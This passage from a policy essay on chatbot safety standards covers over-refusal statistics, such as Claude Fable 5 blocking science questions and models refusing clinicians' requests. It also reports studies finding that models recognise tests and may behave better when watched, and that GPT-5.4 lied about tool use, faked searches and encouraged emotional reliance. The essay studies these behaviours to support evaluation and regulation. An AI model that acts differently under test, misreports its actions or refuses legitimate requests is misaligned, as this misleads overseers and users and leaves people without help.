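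Driving is one of the few fields where a company can make this comparison with real data. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over the same distance in the same areas, average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Waymo's cars had about three, or 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, about 183 compared with 1,024. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

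To compare its cars fairly with human drivers, Waymo left freeways out of the human figures and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusted the human injury-crash rate upward, because people fail to report about a third of these crashes to the police.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, studied an earlier period, covering about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) finds that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of any kind serious enough that a person would typically report them. After removing hundreds of duplicate records, the researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough to count. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other robotaxi companies don't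 publish their mileage.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far, but the crash figures above combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't give a separate death rate. The average human driver is a lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo has also compared its cars with a model of a sober driver who is watching the road, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo argues that its cars are "safe enough" in a separate safety case and treats the crash comparison as a later check.

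For chatbots, most of the necessary data don't exist. Police record serious crashes whether a person or software is driving, but nobody records the bad decisions people make after a web search. Miles measure exposure for both kinds of driver, but chatbots and doctors have no common unit. People who ask a chatbot about chest pain may also be younger than those who phone a doctor, or differ in other ways, so comparing their health afterwards wouldn't show which advice was better. Researchers can solve this problem by assigning people at random, as Bean's team did, but they would need a very large trial to count rare deaths.

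### Whether benefits to millions outweigh rare grave harms

The third standard adds up everything good and bad that a product does. A defender of public chatbots could use it to argue as follows:

1. Chatbots greatly benefit many millions of people.
2. They cause grave harm only rarely.
3. Large benefits to many people can outweigh grave harm to a few.
4. Providers can't prevent the harm without losing most of the benefits.

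If all four claims are true, the remaining harm is acceptable.

Chatbots plausibly benefit millions of people, but the evidence is mostly about use rather than benefit. The 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week evidently find it worthwhile, and many may be right. But people also keep using remedies that don't work. A provider that hasn't measured the benefits has to assume them when it weighs them against counted injuries.

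Serious harm is probably rare per conversation, but with a billion users, even a low rate can mean thousands of victims. Calculating the net effect also requires an estimate of how many people the chatbot saved. This is even harder to estimate than the number it harmed, because someone who survived because a chatbot told them to go to hospital has no reason to file a complaint.

The claim that benefits can outweigh harms is easiest to accept when the two are of the same kind. If a chatbot's health advice saves 1,000 lives and causes ten deaths, most people would want it to exist. The claim is much harder to accept when each person's benefit is small. If a chatbot saves a billion people one minute each, the total is about 1,900 years, or roughly 24 lifetimes, but few people would say this makes up for 20 deaths. Yet societies accept some deaths for convenience, such as the many road deaths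 that would be avoided if nobody drove faster than 20 miles an hour. So the claim isn't absurd, but the size of each person's benefit matters as well as the total.

The weakest claim is that providers can't prevent the harm without losing the benefits. A provider can usually add a safeguard and keep nearly all the benefits, as with the question about jaw pain. Suppose a drug saves 1,000 people and kills ten, and a clearer label would save nine of those ten. The manufacturer should change the label even though the drug already saves far more people than it kills. A net-benefit standard therefore needs the British test alongside it, so that providers must still take reasonable precautions when their products do more good than harm.

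Even a correct total of benefits and harms doesn't show who bears the harm. If a chatbot saves an office worker an hour a week but encourages a teenager to hide his suicidal thoughts, the hour does nothing for the teenager. He may also have benefited from the chatbot, perhaps with his schoolwork, but the gravest harms from chatbots may fall mostly on children and people in crisis, who gain no more than others. A defender of chatbots could compare them to traffic, which endangers pedestrians for the sake of drivers, but the risks and benefits of traffic are spread fairly widely because most pedestrians also travel by car or bus.

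Consent could justify some of this inequality. An adult who uses a chatbot knowing its error rate has accepted a risk. But most users can't know the rate, because providers don't publish one for ordinary use. Children and people in the middle of a psychotic episode can't give meaningful consent. A provider that relies on consent should at least publish what it knows about the risk.

### Refusing too much

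A provider can reduce harmful answers by refusing more questions, but refusals also harm people. Someone who injects drugs and can't find out how to avoid an infection may get one. Harm from refusals is harder to see because a person who got no answer can seldom show what an answer would have prevented, whereas a family can show a court what a chatbot wrote to their son.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, measures both kinds of failure. The company tested the model in seven languages, with harmful requests and with harmless ones on the same sensitive subjects.

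| | Model alone | With the consumer app's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests that got a harmful answer** | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| **Harmless requests that the model refused** | 0% | 0.34% |

Whether the instructions are worth using depends on how many harmless requests there are for each harmful one. If there are 1,000, the model refuses about 70 harmless requests for every harmful answer the instructions prevent. That seems worthwhile if the harmful answer would have helped someone plan an attack, but doubtful for milder harms. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative, and some of the answers it counted as harmful were arguably useful. In one, the model declined to give a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer.

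These tests left out the separate filters that also block requests in the finished product. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as failures. Normally a less capable model answers the blocked questions, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as reporting that more than 95% of sessions never need this. But a low average can again hide frequent blocking for one group, in this case scientists.

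AI models rarely refuse mental health requests, but some of the requests they refuse are reasonable. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused ten of them, mostly questions about psychiatric medicines and requests from clinicians about patient care. Claude Fable 5 refused three, and no other model refused any.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals to rate refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users' ratings averaged 3.64, slightly on the harmful side, and professionals' averaged 4.07, almost exactly neutral. Both groups rated the long-term effects better than the immediate ones. The survey was small, and most of its examples came from news stories and Reddit posts about bad experiences, so it probably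 makes refusals look worse than they usually are. Still, the results don't support the idea that refusing is the safe choice for someone in distress.

A model that refuses more requests isn't reliably safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models that anyone can download and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata refused 41% of harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to 12% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. Some refusals also affected particular groups. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a person who wrote of being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. Most of these models are small and old, so the rates are weak evidence about today's leading chatbots.

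More recent models also differ widely in how often they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put the same 141 questions about protein design to 19 models, which refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of them. The questions came in matched sets that differed mainly in how dangerous the target was. The benchmark scored models on how well they separated risky targets from harmless ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Grok 4.20 did best, at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Even refusing a question about a risky target can be a mistake, because a protein that binds to a toxin might be part of a treatment. Regulators should limit both harmful answers and needless refusals, because a provider can meet a limit on only one by making the other worse.

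### Treating adults as adults

A provider sometimes has to decide whether to give an adult what they ask for, even when the request is clear. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* states the company's principle as "Treat our adult users like adults". By default, the model should not give instructions for suicide, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character kills himself.

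The case for this principle is that adults are usually the best judges of their own interests and already have the right to read novels, medical textbooks and erotica. A company that blocks such material for everyone imposes its own taste on hundreds of millions of people and may push them towards products with fewer safeguards.

The case against loosening safeguards for adults starts with the fact that adults can be vulnerable too. Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT allegedly persuaded that he had broken modern cryptography, was an adult. A chatbot can't be sure that a user is an adult, or that someone who claims to be writing a novel isn't in crisis. Unlike a book, it also adapts what it writes to each reader and can keep doing so all night.

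OpenAI announced plans for an "adult mode" with sexually explicit conversations in October 2025 and shelved them indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* reports that the company's age detection had a 12% error rate and that experts warned of compulsive use and emotional dependency. If that rate means the system takes 12% of minors for adults, 120,000 of every million minors would have had access. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

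The argument for leaving the choice to adults is most convincing for information and fiction, where an adult can stop reading and think it over. It is much weaker for features that may gradually impair the user's judgement, such as a chatbot that acts as a devoted partner, because the argument depends on that judgement.

### The safety a person is entitled to expect

When someone is hurt, a court may have to decide whether a product was safe enough. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets the rules on compensation for defective products and expressly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December). Courts will probably have to decide whether a chatbot already on the market becomes a new product when it gets a new model.

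A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This may differ from what the victim expected. A chatbot doesn't have to be perfect just because a user trusts it completely, and users are still protected if they expect nonsense from it. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the specific needs of its intended users. They can't call a product defective solely because a better one exists.

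Several other rules help people harmed by chatbots:

- Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.
- A company can't exclude its liability in its terms of service.
- A company that controls its software remains liable for defects due to updates, or to a lack of updates needed for safety.
- If a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect because the technology is complex, and shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one unless the company proves otherwise.

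The company isn't liable if scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect at the time, including while the company still controlled the product. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a man who loses his savings by following a chatbot's legal advice would have to claim under another law.

A more basic question is whether bad advice counts as a product defect. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The case was against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone, over a column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's provider could argue that its answers are likewise only information. But a chatbot is software, which the new directive covers, and it composes each answer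 for a particular user. A claimant could therefore argue that the software is defective because it produces dangerous answers, whatever the legal status of any one answer.

### The American risk-utility test

American product law varies by state, but many courts judge design claims with a risk-utility test. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, published by the American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers, sets out a version of this test in which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and its omission made the product not reasonably safe. Claimants usually have to identify that alternative, such as a chatbot that ends role-play when a user mentions suicide. Claimants can have less to prove in California, where the Raines are suing OpenAI. Once a claimant there shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove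 that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The two approaches can lead to different results. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself, and the only known safeguard that would have prevented this would also refuse a million harmless requests a week. Under the risk-utility test, those refusals count against the safer design, and the company might win. Under the European test, the victim's family doesn't need to show an alternative design and can argue that anyone is entitled to expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide, whatever preventing it would require. The company would still cite the refusals, since the court has to consider all the circumstances, but they would not decide the case so directly. In either court, the company would need to have measured how many harmless requests the safeguard refuses and what happens to the people who made them.

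## Testing before release

A company that never tested its chatbot has no test results to use in its defence in court. Testing is most useful before release, when the company can still fix the product or hold it back. In some specialised fields, the law prescribes these tests in detail, including the number of blood samples.

### A home HIV test and a public chatbot

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) sets the rules for HIV tests sold in the European Union. The manufacturer of a rapid test must try it on at least 500 specimens known to be positive, and the test must detect every one. By the rule of three, this gives 95% confidence that the test misses fewer than about 0.6% of such specimens. The test must also give the correct result for at least 99% of uninfected blood donors in a sample of 1,000 or more.

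A version for home use must meet the same requirements, and the manufacturer must also try it with members of the public, including at least 200 people who know they are positive, 400 who don't know their status and 200 at high risk of infection. At least 100 people must read a range of sample results, including faint ones, so that the manufacturer can compare their readings with those of professionals.

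The manufacturer of an HIV test finishes the design before testing starts, knows who will use the product, and has a pass mark that someone else set in advance. A laboratory can establish whether each specimen is positive. A chatbot's provider can freeze one version of the model, with its instructions and filters, for long enough to test it, but the other conditions are harder to meet. Nobody has set a pass mark, and doctors may disagree about the right answer, as they did about the asthma case. The antibodies in a drop of blood also don't depend on what the user knows about HIV, whereas a chatbot has only the information the user types.

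### What each kind of test can show

Providers can draw on four main kinds of test, and each leaves out something important.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmarks**, sets of questions with agreed answers | Which of two models does better on the same questions | How often people ask such questions, and what they do with the answers |
| **Adversarial testing**, in which people or programs try to provoke failures | That a failure is possible, even a rare and severe one | How often it happens to ordinary users |
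| **Trials with real users** | Whether people make better decisions with the product | Failures too rare to occur among a few thousand people |
| **Replayed traffic**, in which a new model answers recorded messages | How often a known failure is likely to occur in ordinary use | Very rare failures, and how users respond to the new answers |

If adversarial testers provoke a dangerous answer in 30 of 100 attempts, the rate in public use could still be one in 1,000 or one in 10 million. Trials with real users are the only tests in the table that measure what people do with an answer, but they are so slow that the models in Bean's trial were already old when the results came out.

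Models can also often recognise a test, and may behave better when they do. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether its own records came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of records from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that 5.1% of replayed traffic was classified as tests, almost the same as for real conversations.

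### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation is OpenAI's method for replaying traffic. For example, if the man with the tight chest had written to an older model last month, the provider could use this method to estimate how its next model would answer people like him.

1. The provider picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it, including the old model's reply.
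2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The provider fixes a way of grading each kind of misbehaviour and counts how often it occurs. OpenAI uses another AI model as the grader, with written instructions. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the provider grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the rates.

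The provider estimates how often a failure will occur when people use a new model by measuring how often it occurs when the new model answers messages that people sent to the old one. This estimate can differ from the real rate because people send the new model different messages, or because the model runs differently in the simulation than in the product. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any remaining difference from the real rate then came mostly from the simulation.

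Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the three earlier models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 of which involved content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

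### What the forecasts got right

A provider deciding whether to release a model will first want to know which failures will become more common. When the real rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was correct in 54%.

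These percentages are 12 and 7 out of the same 13 cases, pooled from three releases. Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremist content, where its prompts provoked no failures in any of the models, so the results couldn't show a change in either direction. When smaller changes count too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. According to OpenAI, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The forecast was closer for the rate at which GPT-5.4 lied about its tools, for example by inventing a search result. The simulation predicted 198 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 207, up from 65 for the previous model.

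Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. A perfect forecast would score 1, but even a crude one would score well, because some failures are about 100 times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

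### Where the forecasts failed

For GPT-5.4, the team mainly compared the simulation with that assumption of no change, and the simulation didn't do better overall. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but for only three of the other nine. Its better results on rates that change are of limited use to a provider, which doesn't know before release which rates those will be.

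| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lying about tools** | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| **Knowingly presenting false information as true** | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| **Calculator hacking** | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| **Encouraging harmful emotional reliance** | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| **Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs** | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

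The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was a sharp fall from the previous model's rate, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. A fake search does little harm by itself. The forecast for emotional reliance matters more to the public, and it was too low by a factor of three.

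Tests of GPT-5.4 on its own conversations suggest that the simulation, not changes in what people asked, caused the worst errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the software it used to generate replies differed from the product's, and has since addressed this.

Williams and colleagues are unusually open about how they made their forecasts. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and a revised set on 20 April, after improving the simulation. They first looked at the real rates on 21 April, so they made the published forecasts after the release but without knowing the outcome. They later corrected two mistakes in the comparisons, and both corrections made their method look worse.

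Less evidence supports the audit for unknown misbehaviour. It would have found calculator hacking before the behaviour reached the public in GPT-5.1, but the researchers established this afterwards, and they knew of no other new misbehaviour in the period. One fairly common behaviour can't show how well the audit finds rarer or subtler ones.

### What a replay can't show

Two published limits on the method appear to conflict. The paper gives the threshold for detecting a new behaviour as about 0.003% of replies, or one in 35,000, while OpenAI's account gives a limit of one in 200,000 messages.

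The first number is the rate above which the researchers could be fairly sure of finding a behaviour that nobody was looking for. They assumed that their audit of 700,000 real conversations would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that should appear 20 times on average has only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten new behaviours, the chance of missing any of them is then at most 5%. The threshold is therefore

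20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%

The second number seems to be the rate below which a sample would contain too few cases of a failure to count. OpenAI doesn't derive it, but it matches the 200,000 conversations in each of the earlier samples. A failure that occurs in one reply in 200,000 would appear once in such a sample on average, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all. A grader can count a known failure from a handful of examples, so this limit is lower than the limit for discovering an unknown failure.

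Both limits are high for a public product. If a chatbot gives 1.2 billion replies a week, a failure that occurs once in 200,000 replies happens 6,000 times a week. A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies happens 120 times a week, but would probably not appear in a replay of a million conversations. For failures this rare, providers still need adversarial testing and forecasts based on how close a model comes to failing.

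The study also left out much of what people do with ChatGPT. It excluded conversations with attached files, so it can't show how the model responds to a photograph of a rash or to blood test results. It excluded business accounts, OpenAI's own staff, software that connects directly to the models, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. It also excluded Temporary Chats, which some people may choose because the subject is embarrassing or frightening. All the remaining conversations used "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, so the results may not apply to the faster models.

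None of the 20 behaviours was bad medical advice. A provider could add a grader for that, but the replay would still stop after the new model's first reply. If the model asks the man with the tight chest whether the pain spreads to his jaw, nobody knows what he would have answered. In early experiments, simulating several more turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' forecasts, but for health questions the user's next answer may determine whether the advice is right.

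Replays are also harder when an assistant takes actions, because a provider can't safely let an unreleased model book real rides or delete real files. OpenAI's team used a second AI model to simulate the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a third model to try to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first the simulation fooled the third model 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulator the original session, the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The test covered coding, where the provider could reconstruct most of the files. A travel site's changing prices may be harder to imitate.

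### Whether outsiders can check

The provider holds the conversations, so outsiders can't easily repeat its tests. Williams and colleagues examined whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their chats.

The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. Using the forecasts, the researchers could identify the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The graders used the models' private reasoning to detect dishonesty, but outside auditors usually can't read that either. Without it, the average error for that group of behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although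 this could be due to chance.

An auditor with only public data could therefore detect a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten, but probably not one that is wrong by a factor of two. For more precision, a regulator would have to let auditors work with recent conversations on the provider's premises.

### Testing duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems resemble the rules for HIV tests but don't specify numerical thresholds. Article 9 requires providers to test before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use.

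Article 43 of the EU AI Act determines who checks that a system meets the requirements. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, the provider assesses its own system. An outside body must assess some biometric systems and, under medical device law, many medical devices. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce those risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet these duties. A company that signs its safety chapter sets its own measurable risk levels, decides in advance which are acceptable, and sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model before release. In most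 cases, it must also use independent evaluators.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Object of the test** | The system in its intended use | The model's capabilities and tendencies |
| **Main concern** | Health, safety and fundamental rights of the people affected | Large-scale harm, including from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation |
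| **Who sets the threshold** | The provider, with help from technical standards | The provider |
| **Who checks** | Often the provider, sometimes an outside body | The AI Office, and usually independent evaluators |

Nothing in either column of the table usually requires a provider to test whether its public chatbot recognises a heart attack. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) explained that general models end up with tests for generic risks such as hate speech because risk standards assume a specific use, which general models lack.

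Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing numbers. If a provider follows an official European standard, the authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal requirement, which is called a "presumption of conformity". Pouget and Zuhdi cited the specification for medical tests such as those for HIV as an example of the detail the Commission looks for. But they reported that Europe's standards bodies were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Consumer and civil rights groups agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process.

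### California's SB 1119

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, sets testing duties specifically for chatbots that children use (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, using the same definition as the state's earlier SB 243. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, therefore expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to staff.

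Every operator must either determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, so it can't avoid its duties by not finding out who is a minor, as it might be able to under most other state laws. For apps, operators will mainly rely on a signal from the phone's operating system or app store that places the user in one of four age brackets. Where that doesn't work, as in a web browser, the operator must meet the standard in California's social media law. The proposed regulations under that law allow methods such as facial analysis and identity documents, but not a user's own statement of age. An operator that excludes children only has to comply with the age rule and publish a description of how it does so.

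**Risk assessment.** Before an operator that allows children releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, it must assess the risks to them. The assessment must cover foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe and foreseeable psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It must also include a summary of any evaluation results, a description of the methods, and citations to the public benchmarks and research consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify doing so. After the assessment, every operator must take reasonable measures against the risks it identified and document those measures. A new model will often count as a substantial modification, because the term covers any update that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance.

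The law doesn't specify which tests to run, how many conversations they must include or what result is good enough. An operator must reduce only the risks its assessment identifies, which gives it an incentive to assess less thoroughly. The standard for psychological harm is whether a "reasonable child" would suffer it, so an operator might argue that it need not consider unusually vulnerable children.

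**Protections for children.** The operator must have a crisis protocol. If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, where that is safe, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. By default, the chatbot may not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and a child may use it for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, though the rules on memory are looser from age 16.

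The operator must also take reasonable measures against 14 behaviours. These include encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern, simulating romantic interest, excessive flattery, and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. Another is trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. An operator who reads this strictly might hesitate to let its chatbot ask a 15-year-old with chest pain any follow-up questions, although telling her to get urgent help should be safe. Other provisions ban selling children's personal information and using personal details from their chats to target advertising.

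The operator must test its interface every two years with representative groups of children and parents to check that they can find and use the safety features. The law requires no other tests with real people, and this one doesn't cover whether children understand the chatbot's answers or act on them safely.

An independent auditor must check an operator's compliance every two years. The auditor must also check it before the operator releases any substantial modification that the operator's own assessment found to increase the risk to children. The auditor's report describes the operator's policies and safeguards, and the tests of whether those safeguards work. The operator sends the state's attorney general a summary within 30 business days and publishes a shorter one within 90 days. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause, but it stays confidential.

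The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on a separate bill, AB 1405. The journalist Ramos reports that the bill creates a state registry for AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as enacted on 9 September, so the second version should apply if the bill takes effect by 1 January 2027. That version omits the rules on auditors' independence and the requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury, presumably because AB 1405 deals with auditors' conduct.

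Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for that child, can sue over violations of the child protections but not over a missing risk assessment or audit.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect, including the age rule |
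| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments and protections for children |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the first interface test |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audit of existing chatbots |
| 1 January 2032 | Audits for operators with yearly revenue under $500 million |

The law deletes SB 243's special protections for known minors, such as reminders to take a break, but the new protections don't start until July 2027. The text seems to leave California with neither set for the first half of that year.

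Earlier drafts were stricter. One would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of the listed harms to a minor, according to digests collected by CalMatters (2026). Others would have required yearly risk assessments and a yearly public report by the attorney general on the audits. The duty to avoid unreasonable risk was vague, but it was the only requirement that would have judged the chatbot's overall safety instead of the operator's compliance with particular steps.

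### Three ways to set a testing duty

Legislators can set a fixed threshold, as the Commission did for HIV tests. The manufacturer then knows what it has to achieve, and a regulator can tell whether it did. This works only if people agree on what counts as a failure and someone is willing to set the threshold. Unlike an HIV test, a chatbot can learn the answers to test questions if its provider trains it on them, so the questions would have to stay secret and change regularly.

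Legislators can instead require a procedure, as they did in SB 1119 and largely in Article 55. A procedure can cover harms nobody has thought of yet, and it doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. But a company can follow every step and still release a bad product. An auditor under SB 1119 could find that an operator completed all the required paperwork, even though its chatbot mishandles one crisis in ten.

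A third possibility is to make providers publish forecasts of how their systems will behave and check them after release. In a short post also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers argue that safety tests should be forecasts with "post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses". Checking the forecasts shows whether a provider understands its own product, without requiring a regulator to choose a threshold for every behaviour.

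A forecasting duty needs a scoring rule that doesn't reward exaggeration. If the law punished only forecasts that were too low, providers would forecast high rates for everything. Williams and colleagues used a rule that avoids this. If a provider forecasts a failure rate p, and a grader then finds K failures in N replies, the penalty is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

On average, a provider gets the lowest penalty by forecasting the failure rate it expects. If a grader finds 20 failures in 100,000 replies, the penalty is about 190.3 for a forecast of 20, 194.2 for a forecast of 10, 196.5 for a forecast of 40, and 218.4 for a forecast of 2.

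A product can be dangerous even when its provider has forecast its failures accurately. A provider could correctly predict that its chatbot will give harmful advice to 10,000 people and then release it anyway. A forecast can also seem accurate because the grader makes the same errors before and after release. If the grader misses half of all failures both times, the forecast can match the measured rate even though the true rate is twice as high.

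The three approaches work best for different failures. A fixed threshold suits a severe failure that experts can define, such as failing to send someone with a clear emergency to hospital. Forecasts suit common failures whose acceptable level is disputed, such as flattery. Procedures are needed to search for failures that nobody has defined, but legislators shouldn't rely on procedures where they could set a threshold.

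### A model duty for health questions

A testing requirement for health questions could combine a threshold with a forecast. The limits below are only examples, but a provider could start working on them immediately.

1. **Scope.** The duty applies to any public assistant that more than a million people in the country use for health questions each month, whether or not the provider advertises it for health. It covers ordinary chats as well as any separate health mode.
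2. **Version.** The provider tests the finished product, including its instructions and filters, and tests each model that free or paying users can get.
3. **Emergencies.** Independent doctors write 1,000 different emergency cases based on real messages and keep them secret. The opening message leaves out facts that a patient might leave out, and a person with the full story answers whatever the assistant asks. In no more than 12 cases may the conversation end without advice to get urgent care.
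4. **Mild cases.** The doctors also write 1,000 cases that need no urgent care. The assistant may send no more than 50 of these patients to an emergency department, and may refuse to help no more than 10.
5. **Users.** Once a year, an independent team randomly assigns 2,400 members of the public to use either the assistant or whatever they would normally use at home. The results must rule out that those with the assistant choose the right level of care more than five percentage points less often.
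6. **Forecast.** Before release, the provider replays 200,000 recent health messages and gives the regulator a forecast of how often the assistant will fail to recommend urgent care that a message calls for. The regulator publishes the forecast and, later, the real rate.

If the assistant really failed in 2% of such emergencies, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing the third test. The cases have to cover different illnesses and patients, not just variants of a few cases. Judging by their results on psychiatric emergencies, many current chatbots could not meet a 2% limit. Even at that limit, if 100,000 people with an emergency asked the assistant each week, 2,000 of them could get the wrong advice, so the regulator should lower the limit as models improve.

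The fourth test prevents a provider from passing the third with an assistant that sends everyone to hospital. The fifth detects cases where the assistant answers well but people misread or ignore the answer. With 1,200 people in each group, a trial has about an 80% chance of passing an assistant that is exactly as good as the alternatives. The trial is yearly because repeating it for every new model would take too long.

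A provider whose new model fails the third or fourth test would keep using the old one for health questions until the new one passes, so nobody would lose access to advice because of a failed test. Providers would not be fined for a wrong forecast. But if the real rate was more than three times the forecast, an outside auditor would run the replay for the next release and have doctors regrade a sample of the answers, including some that the provider's grader had passed.

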